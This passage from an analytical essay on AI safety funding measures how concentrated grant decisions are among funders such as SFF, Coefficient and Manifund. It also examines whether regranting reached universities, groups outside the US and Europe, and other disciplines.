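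Across the whole field, funding from the thirteen funders in Manifund's digest was as concentrated in 2025 as if it came from 1.8 equal funders. That figure rises to 3.0 in 2026 if they all spend what they plan to. Very little of the change is due to the programs described here. The measure squares each funder's share of the total, so small shares barely count, and spreading a small fund's decisions over more people hardly changes the result. If SFF split its whole 2026 budget equally among twelve fully independent recommenders, the field would go from 3.03 to 3.04 equal deciders. If Coefficient gave a tenth of its $1 billion to 100 regrantors, it would go from 3.0 to 3.6.

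For reducing concentration, whose money is regranted seems to matter more than how widely the decisions are spread, and so far the largest funder has mostly kept its grant decisions in house. The main exception is Moskovitz's $29 million for SFF, about 3 percent of what Coefficient expects to give to AI safety this year.

Coefficient committed $160 million to Resolution in a single grant. That is more than SFF's grants from 2019 to 2025, Lightspeed's round and all of Manifund's regrants combined, which total about $151 million. Manifund's regrants alone equal about 3 percent of the grant.

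A $7,200 grant at the right moment can matter more to one person than another million dollars does to a large lab. But small grants can change the field only if a larger funder later backs the same recipients, or if the recipients never need much money. A policy group with 30 staff that Coefficient doesn't want to fund meets neither condition.

### Outsiders

Spreading funding decisions might still help people the usual funders don't know. The lists allow only rough checks of this, and the results aren't very encouraging.

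University researchers are the easiest group to count. The table below includes every SFF grant whose receiving charity was a university or a university's own institute or foundation.

| SFF round | Grants | Amount | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 3 | $1.35M | 6.6% |
| Second half of 2023 | 2 | $0.31M | 3.3% |
| 2024 | 7 | $1.23M | 6.5% |
| 2025 | 3 | $0.58M | 1.7% |

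Universities therefore got less from SFF in 2025 than in early 2023, although the round was much larger. The table leaves out the $1 million that Tallinn gave to MIT on his own in 2023, and university groups funded through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that pays for things universities find hard to buy. Counting those groups makes the fall in universities' share steeper, from 12 percent in early 2023 to 2 percent in 2025.

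The rise in 2024 came almost entirely from the new Fairness Track, which directed 92 percent of that year's university money. The other nine recommenders directed $4,000 between them, and the simulated average accounted for the rest. So a few judges from different circles brought in different recipients, at least for one year. In 2025 there were fewer university grants, and two of the three also had money from other tracks.

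It is harder to count outsiders by country, because the lists rarely give recipients' locations. SFF's 2025 list includes many European groups, such as ones in Prague, Geneva and Paris. Only two recipients seem to be based in Africa, Latin America or the poorer or more distant parts of Asia: the ILINA Program in Kenya ($369,000) and the Singapore AI Safety Hub ($336,000). Together they received about 2 percent of the round. The largest part of each grant came through the Main Track rather than the Fairness Track.

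Manifund's largest recent grant outside the United States and Britain was $150,000 for Lyptus in Sydney. Most of the others were tiny, such as $5,000 in total for people traveling to New Zealand's first AI safety conference. Manifund gave the San Francisco Bay Area, Washington, London and China as examples of the geographic coverage it wanted from its 2025 regrantors.

Some barriers come from the difficulty of paying people in certain countries rather than from the choice of judges. Lightspeed's application had a special clause about China and India, and in the comments on *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* Habryka said that paying people in Russia would also be quite hard. A regrantor in Nairobi or São Paulo might find excellent people and still struggle to get money to them.

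SFF's tables list the purpose of nearly every grant as "General support", so the grants can't be properly counted by discipline. The Future Fund's regrantors seem to have funded the widest range of disciplines. They paid $25,000 to J. Peter Scoblic, an expert on nuclear risk, for forecasts about nuclear war, and $150,000 for a memoir by Moncef Slaoui, who ran the American program to develop Covid vaccines. They also put $30,000 into prizes at a major computer vision conference, for papers on models that hold up against deliberate attacks. But the Future Fund covered far more than AI, so it already planned to fund a wide range of subjects before its regrantors chose any grants. Within AI safety, the clearest newcomers were the students and career changers, most of whom were entering the field's usual line of work.
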